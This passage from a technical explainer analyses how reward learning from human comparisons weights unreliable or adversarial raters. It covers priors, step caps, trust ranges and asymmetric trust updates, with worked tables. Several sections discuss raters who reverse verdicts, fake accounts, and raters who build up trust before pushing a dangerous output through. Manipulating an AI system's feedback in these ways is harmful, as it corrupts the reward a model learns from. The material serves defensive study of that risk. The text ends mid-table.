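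With ten raters, starting from zero gave the correct reward in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When the two groups were equal in number, the result was close to chance, and when adversarial raters were the majority, the method learned the reversed reward.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures in the last column to the arbitrary direction of the initial scores, which favours whichever raters happen to agree with it. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, and these runs tended to go against the majority, so the settings suggest a further cause. Every raw coefficient starts at 0.01, and dividing by that value makes its gradient 100 times larger. While the scores are random, a normalised coefficient of 1 overstates how well any rater agrees with them, so the first step lowers every coefficient. If the score differences are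 roughly normal, this step averages about 0.04 when the initial scores are large, enough to move every raw coefficient from 0.01 to about −0.03. The model would then reverse everyone's verdicts, including the majority's.

A separate test fits this explanation. With a typical initial difference of 0.5, the calculated step is only about 0.007, which leaves the coefficients positive. In that setting, every mixture with a reliable majority gave the correct reward in at least 92% of runs. With a difference of 1.4, the value in the table, none of these mixtures gave the correct reward in more than 35% of runs. If the explanation is right, forbidding negative coefficients for the first few steps would prevent most of these failures.

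The researchers then trained agents on four simulated robot-control tasks. On three of them, they used four raters and compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, and with RIME and MCP, which handle doubtful comparisons one at a time. With one adversary among the four raters, the TriTrust-PBRL agent swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, while an agent trained on the true reward succeeded in about 100%. The RIME agent succeeded about half as often as the TriTrust-PBRL agent, and the PEBBLE and MCP agents almost never did. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater answered at random instead of adversarially.

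On the fourth task, walking, an adversary was more useful than a random rater. The agent scored 263 with 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random raters. Replacing one random rater with an adversary raised the score to 533, because the method could reverse the adversary's verdicts. With two reliable raters, two random ones and an adversary, the full method reached about 950, but levelled off at about 550 without the extra weight on the reward loss. A learner that used the Crowd-BT formula instead of signed coefficients reached about 850 and later fell to about 700.

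Each simulated rater in the robot tasks was reliable, random or reversed on every pair. None had a specific bias, such as a preference for flattery, that the reward model could learn. In the running example, the lenient rater would have a normalised coefficient of 1 and the careful rater 0.14, which would give the lenient rater about 50 times as much influence on each comparison. TriTrust-PBRL limits the range of the coefficients but does not tie any rater's coefficient to a value the designer chose.

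### A squared penalty on the coefficients

The simplest way to add such a tie is to choose a target *a_k* for each rater and add

(λ/2) × Σ (α_k − a_k)²

to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the tie. This is the same as a Gaussian prior on each coefficient. A normal distribution with mean *a_k* and standard deviation SD has a density proportional to exp(−(α_k − a_k)²/(2 × SD²)). Minus its logarithm is the penalty above with λ = 1/SD², plus a constant. A designer who expects a coefficient of 0.5, give or take 0.1, would therefore set λ to 100.

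The penalty's effect depends on whether training sums or averages the loss over comparisons. Summing corresponds to an ordinary prior, so the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty. With an averaged loss, a constant λ has the same relative strength however much data arrives. The table shows where the coefficients settle in the running example when the target is 0.5 for both raters and Δ is again always 2.

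| Comparisons per rater | Lenient, λ = 100 on the total loss | Careful, λ = 100 on the total loss | Lenient, λ = 1 on the average loss | Careful, λ = 1 on the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The two penalties are identical at 100 comparisons. By 10,000, the penalty on the total loss has almost no effect, while the penalty on the average loss still keeps both raters' weights where they were. This lasting effect protects against biased evidence, but it also prevents any amount of good evidence from fully correcting a bad target.

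A penalty on the coefficients works only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards. Otherwise training can enlarge the reward differences while leaving α near its target. Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting. In TriTrust-PBRL, where the largest coefficient is always 1 or −1, the targets would need to be on the same scale.

Gaussian priors on raters are not new. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a 2013 model with such priors on both items and raters. Shejole and colleagues use one centred on zero, with a default standard deviation of 1. If *d* is the score of the output a rater chose minus the score of the other, their update is

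α = ½ Σ*d* / (Σ κ*d*² + 1/SD²),

where κ is a number that the method computes for each comparison, close to 1/4 when the predicted preference is weak. Every coefficient starts at 0.8, but that value only tells the search where to begin. The prior pulls towards zero, so raters with few comparisons lose influence.

Adding only *a*/SD² to the numerator pulls the weight towards a target *a* instead. Suppose SD is 0.25, κ is 1/4, and a rater has judged 20 pairs whose scores differ by 1.

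| Rater | Prior centred on 0 | Prior centred on 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons yet | 0 | 0.80 |
| Agrees with the scores on all 20 pairs | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Disagrees on all 20 pairs | −0.48 | 0.13 |

The centre determines whether the learner reverses the dissenting rater's verdicts or still gives them a small positive weight. The small positive weight is much better if the dissenter is the careful rater and the scores are biased.

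Shejole and colleagues' experiments also show when learning rater coefficients is worthwhile. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The difference was much larger when they added simulated spammers. But in simulations with no adversaries and few comparisons, the plain model did better, because there were too few data to estimate an extra parameter for every rater. A strong penalty towards equal coefficients would bring the rater-specific model close to the plain one in such cases.

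### A penalty on shares of the total weight

A designer may care more about each rater's share of the total weight than about coefficients. Let *s_k* be a rater's score, *w_k* their share and *w0_k* their starting share. One can choose the shares that maximise

Σ *w_k* *s_k* − λ Σ *w_k* ln(*w_k*/*w0_k*).

The first term is the average score, weighted by influence. The second is λ times the KL divergence from the starting shares, which is zero if nothing has changed. At the maximum, a small transfer of weight between any two raters must bring no gain, so *s_k* − λ ln(*w_k*/*w0_k*) must be the same for everyone. Hence

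*w_k* is proportional to *w0_k* × exp(*s_k*/λ).

With equal starting shares and scores of 0.57 and 0.95, the lenient rater gets 0.594 of the weight at λ = 1 and 0.978 at λ = 0.1. For any two raters,

*w_i*/*w_j* = (*w0_i*/*w0_j*) × exp((*s_i* − *s_j*)/λ).

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two raters can change by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), however much evidence arrives. The same limit applies to one rater's odds against all the others combined. A designer who wants those odds to no more than double can set λ to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. A rater who starts with 10% of the weight can then never have more than about 18%.

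The table also shows what happens if the reward model copies the raters in proportion to their shares, as in the earlier feedback loop, and the downside of the penalty when the scores come from audited items.

| λ | Largest change in odds | Lenient rater's share, scores 0.95 and 0.57 | Lenient rater's share after the feedback loop settles | Careful rater's share, audited scores 0.90 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
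| 5 | 1.2 times | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

At λ = 1, the loop leaves the lenient rater with barely more than an equal share of the weight, compared with 0.85 in the earlier calculation without a penalty. If the designer starts the careful rater at 0.90, the lenient rater ends with about 0.08. But the same λ gives the careful rater only 0.57 when audits clearly favour them, so a designer with good audits should use a smaller λ or account for the audit results in the starting shares.

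The bound holds only if the scores are averages, because totals grow with the number of verdicts. The starting shares must also stay fixed. If each round's result becomes the next round's starting point, the changes multiply. Ten rounds at λ = 1 with the same scores then give the lenient rater a share of 0.978, the same as one round at λ = 0.1.

### What existing methods pull towards

Three recent methods adjust for unreliable feedback when training language models. All build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × ln(new probability/original probability) as the reward of a response, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones times exp(reward/β). The rater shares follow the same rule, with the starting shares in place of the original model.

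*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, whose method is called RGPO, estimate the reliability of each rater. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates the reliability of each comparison.

| Method | What it estimates | What it judges verdicts against | What it pulls towards |
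|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Whether each verdict is correct, and each rater's reliability | The language model's own preferences | A starting reliability of 0.9, which fades |
| RGPO | A table of error rates for each rater | Other raters' verdicts | Consensus |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | A weight for each comparison | The language model's own preferences | Full reliability |

RE-PO uses the Crowd-BT formula. If the language model gives probability *p* to a rater's choice and the rater's reliability is *t*, the probability that the verdict is correct is

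*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)).

With *t* = 0.9, this probability is 0.90 when the model is undecided, 0.69 when *p* is 0.20, and 0.32 when *p* is 0.05. When it is below one half, the verdict trains the model mostly in the opposite direction. After each batch, the rater's new reliability is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the average probability for their verdicts in that batch. The update has no term that pulls reliability back toward 0.9, and after 22 updates the starting value directly accounts for less than a tenth of the estimate.

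Cao and colleagues prove that if the language model's preferences are perfectly calibrated, the estimates converge to the true reliabilities from any starting value between 0 and 1. In practice the starting value mattered, probably because the model was changing at the same time. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. Mistral-7B scored 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, and 28.5% with ordinary DPO. That test treated all the data as coming from one rater. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues warn that if the initial model is badly misaligned, the method may assign high confidence to wrong verdicts.

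RGPO fits the Dawid-Skene model to the raters' verdicts, with no prior on the raters. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. A comparison gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split three to two, and 0.88 if they are unanimous. RGPO also discards comparisons it infers to be ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple voting. With Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Some other results were slightly worse than the baseline.

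RGPO shows the risk of estimating reliability without a prior. Some MultiPref annotators had estimated reliabilities below 0.4, compared with an average of 0.65, and the researchers traced these low estimates mainly to people who had labelled very few items. One correct verdict out of three gives a simple success rate of 0.33, whereas a prior with mean 0.65 and strength 20 would bring the estimate to 0.61.

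Reliability-weighted DPO gives each comparison a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the probability that the reported verdict matches the true preference. At 1 the comparison counts as in ordinary DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 the method reverses the verdict. A penalty based on −ln *w* is zero at *w* = 1 and rises as *w* falls, but it levels off, so a reversal adds only a limited penalty. A comparison keeps its full weight unless it conflicts strongly enough with the model's predictions.

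Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on data in which they had randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the verdicts. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original data. The reliability-weighted version won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the comparisons, while ordinary DPO trained on the altered data won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. PLC-DPO, an earlier method, did about as well as the reliability-weighted version. However, the reliability-weighted method was poor at identifying individual errors. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed comparisons and 11–13% of the others.

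This reflects a limit on what can be inferred from one verdict. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true scores are known, and a verdict has a 50% chance of being reversed, the chance of misjudging whether it was reversed is 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two scores. At a difference of 2, that is 12%. A weight for each rater can be estimated from hundreds of verdicts, so it can capture a consistent tendency that no single comparison reveals. But these experiments reversed verdicts at random, which creates no such tendency, so they do not test protection against biased raters.

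All three methods can favour a biased majority. If most raters prefer flattery, RGPO will tend to treat that preference as the truth. The other two will learn the preference from the data and then treat the careful rater's verdicts as probable errors. The pull towards full reliability slows this down because it keeps mildly contradicted verdicts at full weight, but it also gives the majority's verdicts full weight.

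### Letting the designer supply the target

A designer can replace these default targets with values based on audits or on how the raters were recruited. In RE-PO, each update could then combine 80% of the old reliability, 10% of the new batch's average confidence and 10% of the target. If the model's average confidence in the lenient rater's verdicts stays at 0.95 and the target is 0.70, reliability settles at 0.825. Under the original rule, it would reach 0.95.

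*E3mo-Bench*, the benchmark of emotion in videos, already includes a target chosen by the designer, since its Beta prior favours annotators who are fairly reliable but make some mistakes, but this target is the same for everyone. Setting different targets for different raters can determine the sign of the reward in TriTrust-PBRL even when adversaries are in the majority, which a common target cannot do.

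With one reliable rater and three adversaries, the correct solution has coefficients of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the reversed one has −1, 1, 1 and 1. Both fit the verdicts equally well, so the one with the smaller squared penalty has the lower total loss.

| Targets | Penalty for the correct solution | Penalty for the reversed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 6λ | 2λ |
| 1 for the reliable rater, 0 for the others | 1.5λ | 3.5λ |

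If every rater's target is full reliability, the penalty favours the reward that fits the majority of raters, which here is the wrong one. If each rater has a separate target, a single rater whom the designer has good reason to trust is enough to make the penalty favour the correct reward. In general, the correct solution has the lower penalty if the products of each rater's correct coefficient and target add up to a positive number.

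A lower penalty does not guarantee that training will find that solution. If all four raters start with equal influence, the three adversaries will still set the initial direction of the reward. The designer should therefore also start the coefficients at the targets, so that the reward model first learns from the trusted rater alone. The other three raters' verdicts can then push their coefficients below zero, which makes those verdicts useful. Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors for the sign of the reward as future work, but have not tested this arrangement.

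The designer's choice then carries more risk. If the supposedly reliable rater is the adversary, the same penalty will favour the reversed reward, even against three honest raters. Spreading the non-zero targets over several audited raters makes the result less dependent on one judgement. Keeping the targets for unaudited raters at zero also helps, because those raters then do not influence the direction of the reward until their verdicts show a consistent relation to it.

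## Limiting how fast and how far trust can move

A penalty discourages changes in trust but doesn't prevent them. A designer who wants a firmer guarantee can restrict the changes directly, with a low learning rate, a cap on each step, or a fixed range around the starting value. Only the range permanently limits how far trust can move, but people often confuse the three controls because they all make trust look stable at first.

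### Rate, step and range

Let *t* be the current trust in a rater, and let *x* be the share of the rater's latest batch of verdicts that scored as correct. A learning rate η moves trust a fixed fraction of the way from *t* to *x*:

*t* ← *t* + η × (*x* − *t*).

This is a moving average. A step cap δ limits the size of each change, whatever change the learner proposes:

*t* ← *t* + min(δ, max(−δ, proposed change)).

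A range limits trust to a distance *R* from its starting value *m*:

*t* ← min(*m* + *R*, max(*m* − *R*, proposed value)).

Suppose trust in the lenient rater starts at 0.70, the evidence stays at 0.95, and the designer doesn't want trust to pass 0.85. Under the moving average, the gap between trust and the evidence starts at 0.25 and is multiplied by 1 − η at each update. Trust reaches 0.85 when the gap is 0.10, after ln(0.10/0.25)/ln(1 − η) updates.

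| Control | Updates until trust reaches 0.85 | Where trust ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 92 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 | 916 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate of 0.01 with a step cap of 0.001 | 150 | 0.95 |
| Range of 0.60 to 0.80 | Never | 0.80 |

The starting value gradually loses its influence on a moving average, even with a slow learning rate, so a slow rate is not a prior. At a rate of 0.01, the starting value accounts for only a tenth of the estimate after about 230 updates. The step cap doesn't preserve the starting value's influence either, but it limits the damage from a sudden fault. If the reward model breaks and scores a whole batch from a trusted rater as wrong, a learning rate of 0.01 lowers trust from 0.70 to 0.693, while the step cap lets it fall only to 0.699.

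Under the log-odds rule, restricting trust to between 0.60 and 0.80 keeps each rater's weight between 0.41 and 1.39, so no rater can have more than 3.4 times the influence of another, however long the bias lasts. With the biased evidence from the running example, the lenient rater ends at 0.80 and the careful rater at 0.60. The lenient rater then has 77% of their combined weight, down from 91% without a range, but still more than the careful rater, who is more accurate. With audited items, the careful rater has 77%, compared with 84% if trust matched the true accuracies.

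Separate starting values can also preserve the order in which raters are trusted. If trust in the careful rater starts at 0.90 and trust in the lenient one at 0.60, and neither can move more than 0.10 from its starting value, the careful rater never falls below 0.80 and the lenient one never rises above 0.70. But the designer has to keep the centre of each range fixed. Moving it to the latest trust value every month would limit only how far trust can move each month, and the lenient rater could go from 0.70 to 0.95 in three months.

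Applying a step cap to single verdicts can also change where trust settles. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a cap of 0.001, a correct verdict adds 0.001 and a wrong one subtracts 0.001 whenever trust is between 0.10 and 0.90, so trust tends to rise for anyone who is right more than half the time. Even on audited items, the lenient rater's trust would rise from 0.70 to about 0.93, although the rater's accuracy is 0.60. Averaging 100 verdicts before applying the cap avoids this, because the proposed changes are then small when trust is close to the rater's true accuracy.

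### Limits per rater and per day

These calculations are all in numbers of updates. If the learner updates trust after every verdict, trust in prolific raters changes faster, as it does under a Beta prior. At a learning rate of 0.01, trust in a lenient rater who gives 500 verdicts a day would pass 0.85 on the first day, while trust in one who gives 10 a day would pass it on the tenth. A cap of 0.001 per verdict has the same weakness. If 95% of verdicts are scored as correct, trust rises by an average of 0.0009 per verdict and reaches 0.85 after about 167 verdicts, which would take the first rater less than a day and the second 17 days.

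The simplest remedy is to update each rater once a day, using the average of that day's verdicts. At a rate of 0.01, both raters would then need 92 days. However, this gives a day with one verdict as much weight as a day with 500. A better rule combines two limits, for example a learning rate of 0.001 per verdict up to a total of 0.01 per day. A rater who gives one verdict a day then needs 916 days to reach 0.85, and no rater can reach it in fewer than 92.

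Daily limits don't help much if one person can open many accounts. Suppose 100 lenient accounts start at 0.70 and each rises to 0.71 within ten days, which a cap of 0.001 per day allows. Each account gains only 0.048 in weight, but together they gain more than the combined weight of five raters at 0.70. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) concludes that rate limits work only if identities have a cost. The designer of a system with open registration could require new accounts to pass an audit before they get any weight, or limit the total weight all new accounts can gain in a day.

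### The step cap in TriTrust-PBRL

TriTrust-PBRL, the method that learns a signed coefficient for each rater, includes an optional step cap. At the end of each training step, the algorithm can limit the change in every normalised coefficient:

|new coefficient − old coefficient| ≤ δ.

The limit applies to each rater once per step, however many of that rater's comparisons are in the batch, so trust in prolific raters has the same maximum speed as trust in anyone else. Hosseini and colleagues report no test of this limit. Their experiments on the method's components cover the bounding, the normalisation and the extra weight on the reward loss.

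Their other results give some idea of a suitable cap. In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversary, every normalised coefficient started at 1, and the adversary's settled at about −0.84 within the first few dozen of 400 steps. It fell this quickly even though the learning rate for trust was a tenth of the reward model's, partly because normalisation enlarges the early steps. For the coefficient to fall by the same 1.84 within 400 steps, the cap would have to be at least 0.0046 per step. With a cap of 0.001, the coefficient would still be at least 0.60 at the end of training, so the reward model would learn from the adversary's verdicts as if they were mostly sincere.

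A looser cap might help with a different problem. When the reward model began with large random scores, the first training step probably made every coefficient negative, which reversed the majority's verdicts. A cap of 0.1 would keep all the coefficients positive for at least nine steps, during which the majority could begin to correct the reward.

If the cap applies only to the normalised coefficient, a burst of biased evidence can keep shifting trust after the burst has ended. TriTrust-PBRL recalculates the normalised coefficients from raw ones at every step, so if the burst pushes a raw coefficient a long way, the capped value will keep moving in that direction. Resetting the raw coefficient to match the capped value prevents this.

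### A sender who manages a slowly updated score

Raters who care about their influence might try to exploit a slow update by building up trust with accurate verdicts, using that trust to get inaccurate ones accepted, and then starting again. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) analyses a closely related problem, in which a seller of refurbished phones deals with a long series of one-time buyers.

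Each phone is either good or a lemon, and only the seller knows which. The seller always describes good phones as good, but can either admit that a phone is a lemon and lose the sale, or lie. Buyers see a public score and assume it is the chance that the seller would admit to a lemon. The score is a moving average with rate ρ. An admission moves it towards 1, and a detected lie moves it towards 0. Undetected lies and sales of good phones leave it unchanged.

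If the seller lies about a share *u* of lemons and buyers or inspectors detect a share γ of the lies, the score comes to rest at

(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + γ*u*).

The rate ρ doesn't appear in this formula, so a slower update would only make the score take longer to reach its resting value. With γ = 0.3, a seller who lies about half the lemons has a resting score of 0.77 instead of 0.50.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin then ask whether cycles of honesty and lying could earn more than holding the score at the best single level. They treat credibility as a stock that the seller can build up or spend. When the score changes slowly, the price of a unit of credibility depends only on the current score, so a cycle that returns to its starting point gains nothing. For a given ρ, they prove that no strategy can beat the best single level by more than

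½ × ((1 − *p*)/(γ*pM*) + (1 − γ)/γ²) × ρ

sales per period. Here *p* is the share of good phones, and *M* measures the buyers' tolerance of risk. It is higher when buying a lemon costs them little or missing a good phone costs them a lot.

In the main example, *p* and γ are both 0.3 and *M* is 1. The best single level is a score of 0.77, which earns 0.4225 sales per period, compared with 0.30 for a seller who always tells the truth or always lies. At ρ = 0.05 the bound allows an extra 0.39 sales, so it guarantees almost nothing. At ρ = 0.001 it allows only 0.008, or about 2% of sales. But cycles gained very little even at ρ = 0.05, where a numerical search found that the best possible strategy earned at most 0.0005 more than a simple cutoff. Under a cutoff, the seller lies whenever the score is above a chosen level and tells the truth below it.

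The seller's profit from undetected lies remains, however slow the update. It depends on how many lies come to light.

| Share of lies detected | Extra sales per 100 periods, compared with 30 for constant honesty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33.5 |
| 10% | 25.3 |
| 30% | 12.3 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0 |

Buyers could also remove the profit from managing the score by correcting it for undetected lies. When the score changes slowly, the seller's best long-run strategy against such buyers is either always to tell the truth or always to lie.

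The resting bias carries over to raters more easily than the limit on cycles, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose a learner records every correct verdict but detects only 30% of the wrong ones, perhaps because it relies on complaints. The lenient rater, with a true accuracy of 0.60, would then have a resting trust of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40) = 0.83. Auditing verdicts at random removes this bias because correct and wrong verdicts are equally likely to be checked. A designer who knows the detection rate can instead calculate the true accuracy from the resting trust.

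The limit on cycles assumes that the seller values every sale equally and can switch between honesty and lying without penalty, which may not be true of raters. When Arcaklioglu and Eksin made demand seasonal, the seller gained up to 5.4% by building credibility before the peak and using it up during the peak. A rater who wants to get one dangerous output approved is in a similar position, because one moment matters much more than the rest. The seasonal gain was largest when the season lasted 200 periods, the shortest they tested, and negligible at 1,000 periods. Slower updates would leave this opportunity in place and, by the same formulas, would mainly make longer seasons worth exploiting.

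### Bounding the influence of one source

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) presents a trust system for vehicles that warn one another about road hazards. It addresses attackers who time their lies in this way, reporting potholes correctly to build a reputation and then hiding a serious accident. Vehicles that witness an event rate the others' reports about it and send the ratings to a central authority, which combines them into a trust score for each vehicle. Attackers can also send false ratings to praise one another and discredit honest vehicles.

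IPEK limits what a single rating can do. Let ℓ be the rating, between 0 and 1, and let *w* be the weight of the vehicle that gave it, which is that vehicle's own trust score multiplied by a separate measure of its credibility as a rater. Taken alone, the rating implies a trust score of

½ + *w* × (ℓ − ½).

Since ℓ is at most ½ from the middle, the rating can move the score at most *w*/2 from neutral. A vehicle with a weight of 0.4 can move another's score only between 0.30 and 0.70, and a vehicle with no credibility can't move it at all. For AI feedback, a designer could use the same formula to limit how far one rater's verdict moves the estimated quality of an output, or replace ½ with another starting value.

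The bound covers one rating, so several colluding raters can move a score further. IPEK counters this by comparing each vehicle's ratings with the median of the other vehicles' ratings. A vehicle that consistently deviates by a large amount loses half its remaining credibility in each round, while one whose average deviation is 0.1 keeps a credibility of at least 0.8. This works only while most of the vehicles rating the same target are honest. In simulations, IPEK and the two systems it was compared with all failed once colluding attackers who also falsified ratings made up about a third of the vehicles.

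Limits on influence can also adapt to each participant's record. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes this approach for recommender systems, where people may submit fake ratings to promote a product. The limits also discard some information from genuine raters. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender robust against *n* fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine one. If this loss follows the logarithm exactly, it is only one and a half times as large for 1,000 fake raters as for 100.

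### When a trusted rater becomes unreliable

The limits that slow an undeserved rise in trust also slow its fall when a rater gets worse. Suppose the careful rater has reached a trust of 0.90 on audited items and then starts approving everything, because of fatigue or because someone else has taken over the account. Accuracy immediately falls to 0.60. The table shows how long trust takes to fall to 0.70, even with perfect audits.

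| Control | Updates until trust falls from 0.90 to 0.70 |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 110 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 | 1,099 |
| Learning rate of 0.01 with a step cap of 0.001 | 200 |
| Range of 0.80 to 1.00 | Never |

The rater begins this period with a weight of 2.20 under the log-odds rule, although an accuracy of 0.60 warrants a weight of only 0.41. A slow update therefore makes a trusted account more valuable to an attacker. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's example with ρ = 0.05, a seller who started with a score of 0.95 made about 7 more sales in total than the long-run rate would give. That advantage is roughly proportional to 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.001 it would be about 350 sales.

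Applying the limits only to automatic updates can reduce this drawback, because staff can still suspend a rater at once on clear evidence. IPEK instead excludes a vehicle automatically when its score stays below a threshold for three rounds in a row. This protects honest vehicles from a single burst of bad ratings, but with 50-second rounds, an attacker can remain in the system for at least 100 seconds after its score first falls below the threshold. For raters, the extra time from slow limits helps only if someone uses it to check for drift.

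### Letting trust fall faster than it rises

Trust can also rise and fall at different rates. A correct verdict raises it by *a* × (1 − *t*) and a wrong one lowers it by *b* × *t*, with *b* larger than *a*. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, trust in the unreliable rater above falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after about 24 audited verdicts instead of 110.

IPEK makes the difference larger for important events. A vehicle's rating drops from 0.8 to 0.265 if it lies once about an accident at a critical location. The vehicle then needs nine correct reports about similarly serious events to recover, or 43 about trivial ones, so attackers can't easily repair their reputation by reporting potholes.

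Models of human trust use similar rules. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which deals with parties that cooperate and compete at the same time, gives typical rates of 0.10 for building trust and 0.30 for losing it. In a simulation with the same three-to-one ratio in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), trust took about 60 steps of cooperation to rise from 0.20 to nearly 1, and about 15 steps of defection to fall from 1 to nearly 0. The ratio comes from research on how people behave, for example in marriages or after a product fails, which gives little evidence about which ratio would help a learner estimate accuracy.

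In fact, any ratio other than one makes the estimate wrong. If a share *q* of a rater's verdicts score as correct, and *k* is the ratio *b*/*a*, trust settles around

*q* / (*q* + *k* × (1 − *q*)).

The odds of trust, *t*/(1 − *t*), are then the correct odds divided by *k*, so under the log-odds rule every rater's weight falls by ln *k*, or 1.10 when *k* is 3.

| Evidence | Rater | Share scored as correct | Resting trust, equal speeds | Resting trust, falling three times as fast |
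|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited items | Careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Audited items | Lenient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the generous reward model | Careful | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Agreement with the generous reward model | Lenient | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

With audited items, the faster fall widens the gap between the two raters, but it also gives the lenient rater a negative weight even though they are right more often than not. With biased evidence, it mainly hurts the careful rater, because the lenient rater rarely disagrees with the reward model and so rarely incurs the higher penalty. Starting from 0.70, the careful rater's trust falls below 0.5 after about 38 verdicts, which makes their weight negative. If trust rose and fell at the same speed, it would settle at 0.57. The asymmetry also slows the lenient rater's rise to 0.85, from 92 verdicts to about 225, but the careful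 rater loses all positive influence long before that.

The damage is greatest when criticism is most needed. In the earlier example of declining quality, where the careful rater's agreement falls to 0.43, their resting trust would fall to 0.20. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* adds a ceiling on trust recovery that drops as damage to a party's reputation accumulates. A similar ceiling for raters could keep trust in a careful rater low even after the designer repaired the reward model.

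Asymmetric penalties suit IPEK better because its evidence is more reliable. Honest vehicles misperceive an event at most 10% of the time, and less often when they are close to it. One whose reports are judged wrong 5% of the time still settles at 0.79 for the most serious events. IPEK also reduces the penalty when either vehicle had a poor view, multiplying it by

(1 − 2*p*₁) × (1 − 2*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two vehicles' chances of misperceiving the event. A designer could treat a reward model as one of the observers. If its verdicts were no better than a coin toss, the factor would be zero and disagreeing with it would cost a rater nothing. The same factor would have to apply to increases in trust too. Otherwise every rater's trust would rise towards 1, and the lenient rater's would rise fastest.

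A simpler policy is to let trust fall quickly only after errors on audited items, and to make it rise and fall at the same slow speed when it is updated on agreement with the reward model. If trust comes entirely from audits, the designer can also correct the bias in its resting level by multiplying the odds by *k* before computing weights. This returns the careful rater's 0.75 to 0.90 and the lenient rater's 0.33 to 0.60, and trust still falls quickly when a reliable rater starts making mistakes.

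## Choosing how tight the prior should be

Limits that slow undeserved trust also delay trust in raters who deserve it, so a designer has to decide how strict the limits should be. With a Beta prior, this means choosing n0. A designer who is willing to guess the raters' accuracy and the bias in the evidence about them can calculate the best value.

### Three sources of error

Let *p* be a rater's true accuracy and *q* the share of their verdicts that score as correct. The bias in the evidence is *b* = *q* − *p*. It is zero for audited items and 0.35 for the lenient rater when agreement with the generous reward model is the evidence. Trust is a weighted average of the prior mean *m* and the rater's observed score, so after *n* verdicts, of which *s* scored as correct, it misses the true accuracy by

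trust − *p* = (n0 × (*m* − *p*) + (*s* − *np*)) / (n0 + *n*).

On average *s* − *np* equals *nb*, and chance makes *s* vary around its average with variance *nq*(1 − *q*). The expected squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance:

((n0 × (*m* − *p*) + *nb*)² + *nq*(1 − *q*)) / (n0 + *n*)².

The numerator combines the error in the prior, the bias in the evidence and the sampling noise. Raising n0 gives more weight to the error in the prior and less to the other two.

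With unbiased evidence, setting the derivative with respect to n0 to zero gives

n0 = *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* − *p*)².

The best strength does not depend on how many verdicts there are. It is the number of real verdicts that would give an estimate as accurate as the designer's guess, because *p*(1 − *p*)/n0 is the squared error of an estimate based on n0 real verdicts. A starting value of 0.70 is wrong by 0.20 for the careful rater, which makes it as accurate as 0.09/0.04 = 2.25 audited verdicts. For the lenient rater it is wrong by only 0.10, which makes it as accurate as 0.24/0.01 = 24 verdicts.

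Designers do not know *p* in advance, but they can average the numerator and denominator of the fraction separately over the raters they expect. For equal numbers of careful and lenient raters, the best single strength is 0.165/0.025 = 6.6. A strength of 200 would be best only if most raters' accuracies were within about 0.03 of the starting value.

### When the evidence is biased

Bias can reverse this conclusion. If a rater's score errs in the same direction as the starting value and by at least as much, every increase in n0 reduces the expected error, and fixed trust is best. Scoring raters by their agreement with the generous reward model biases both raters' scores in this way. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) after 100 verdicts with a starting value of 0.70.

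| Prior strength n0 | Careful, audited | Lenient, audited | Careful, agreement | Lenient, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
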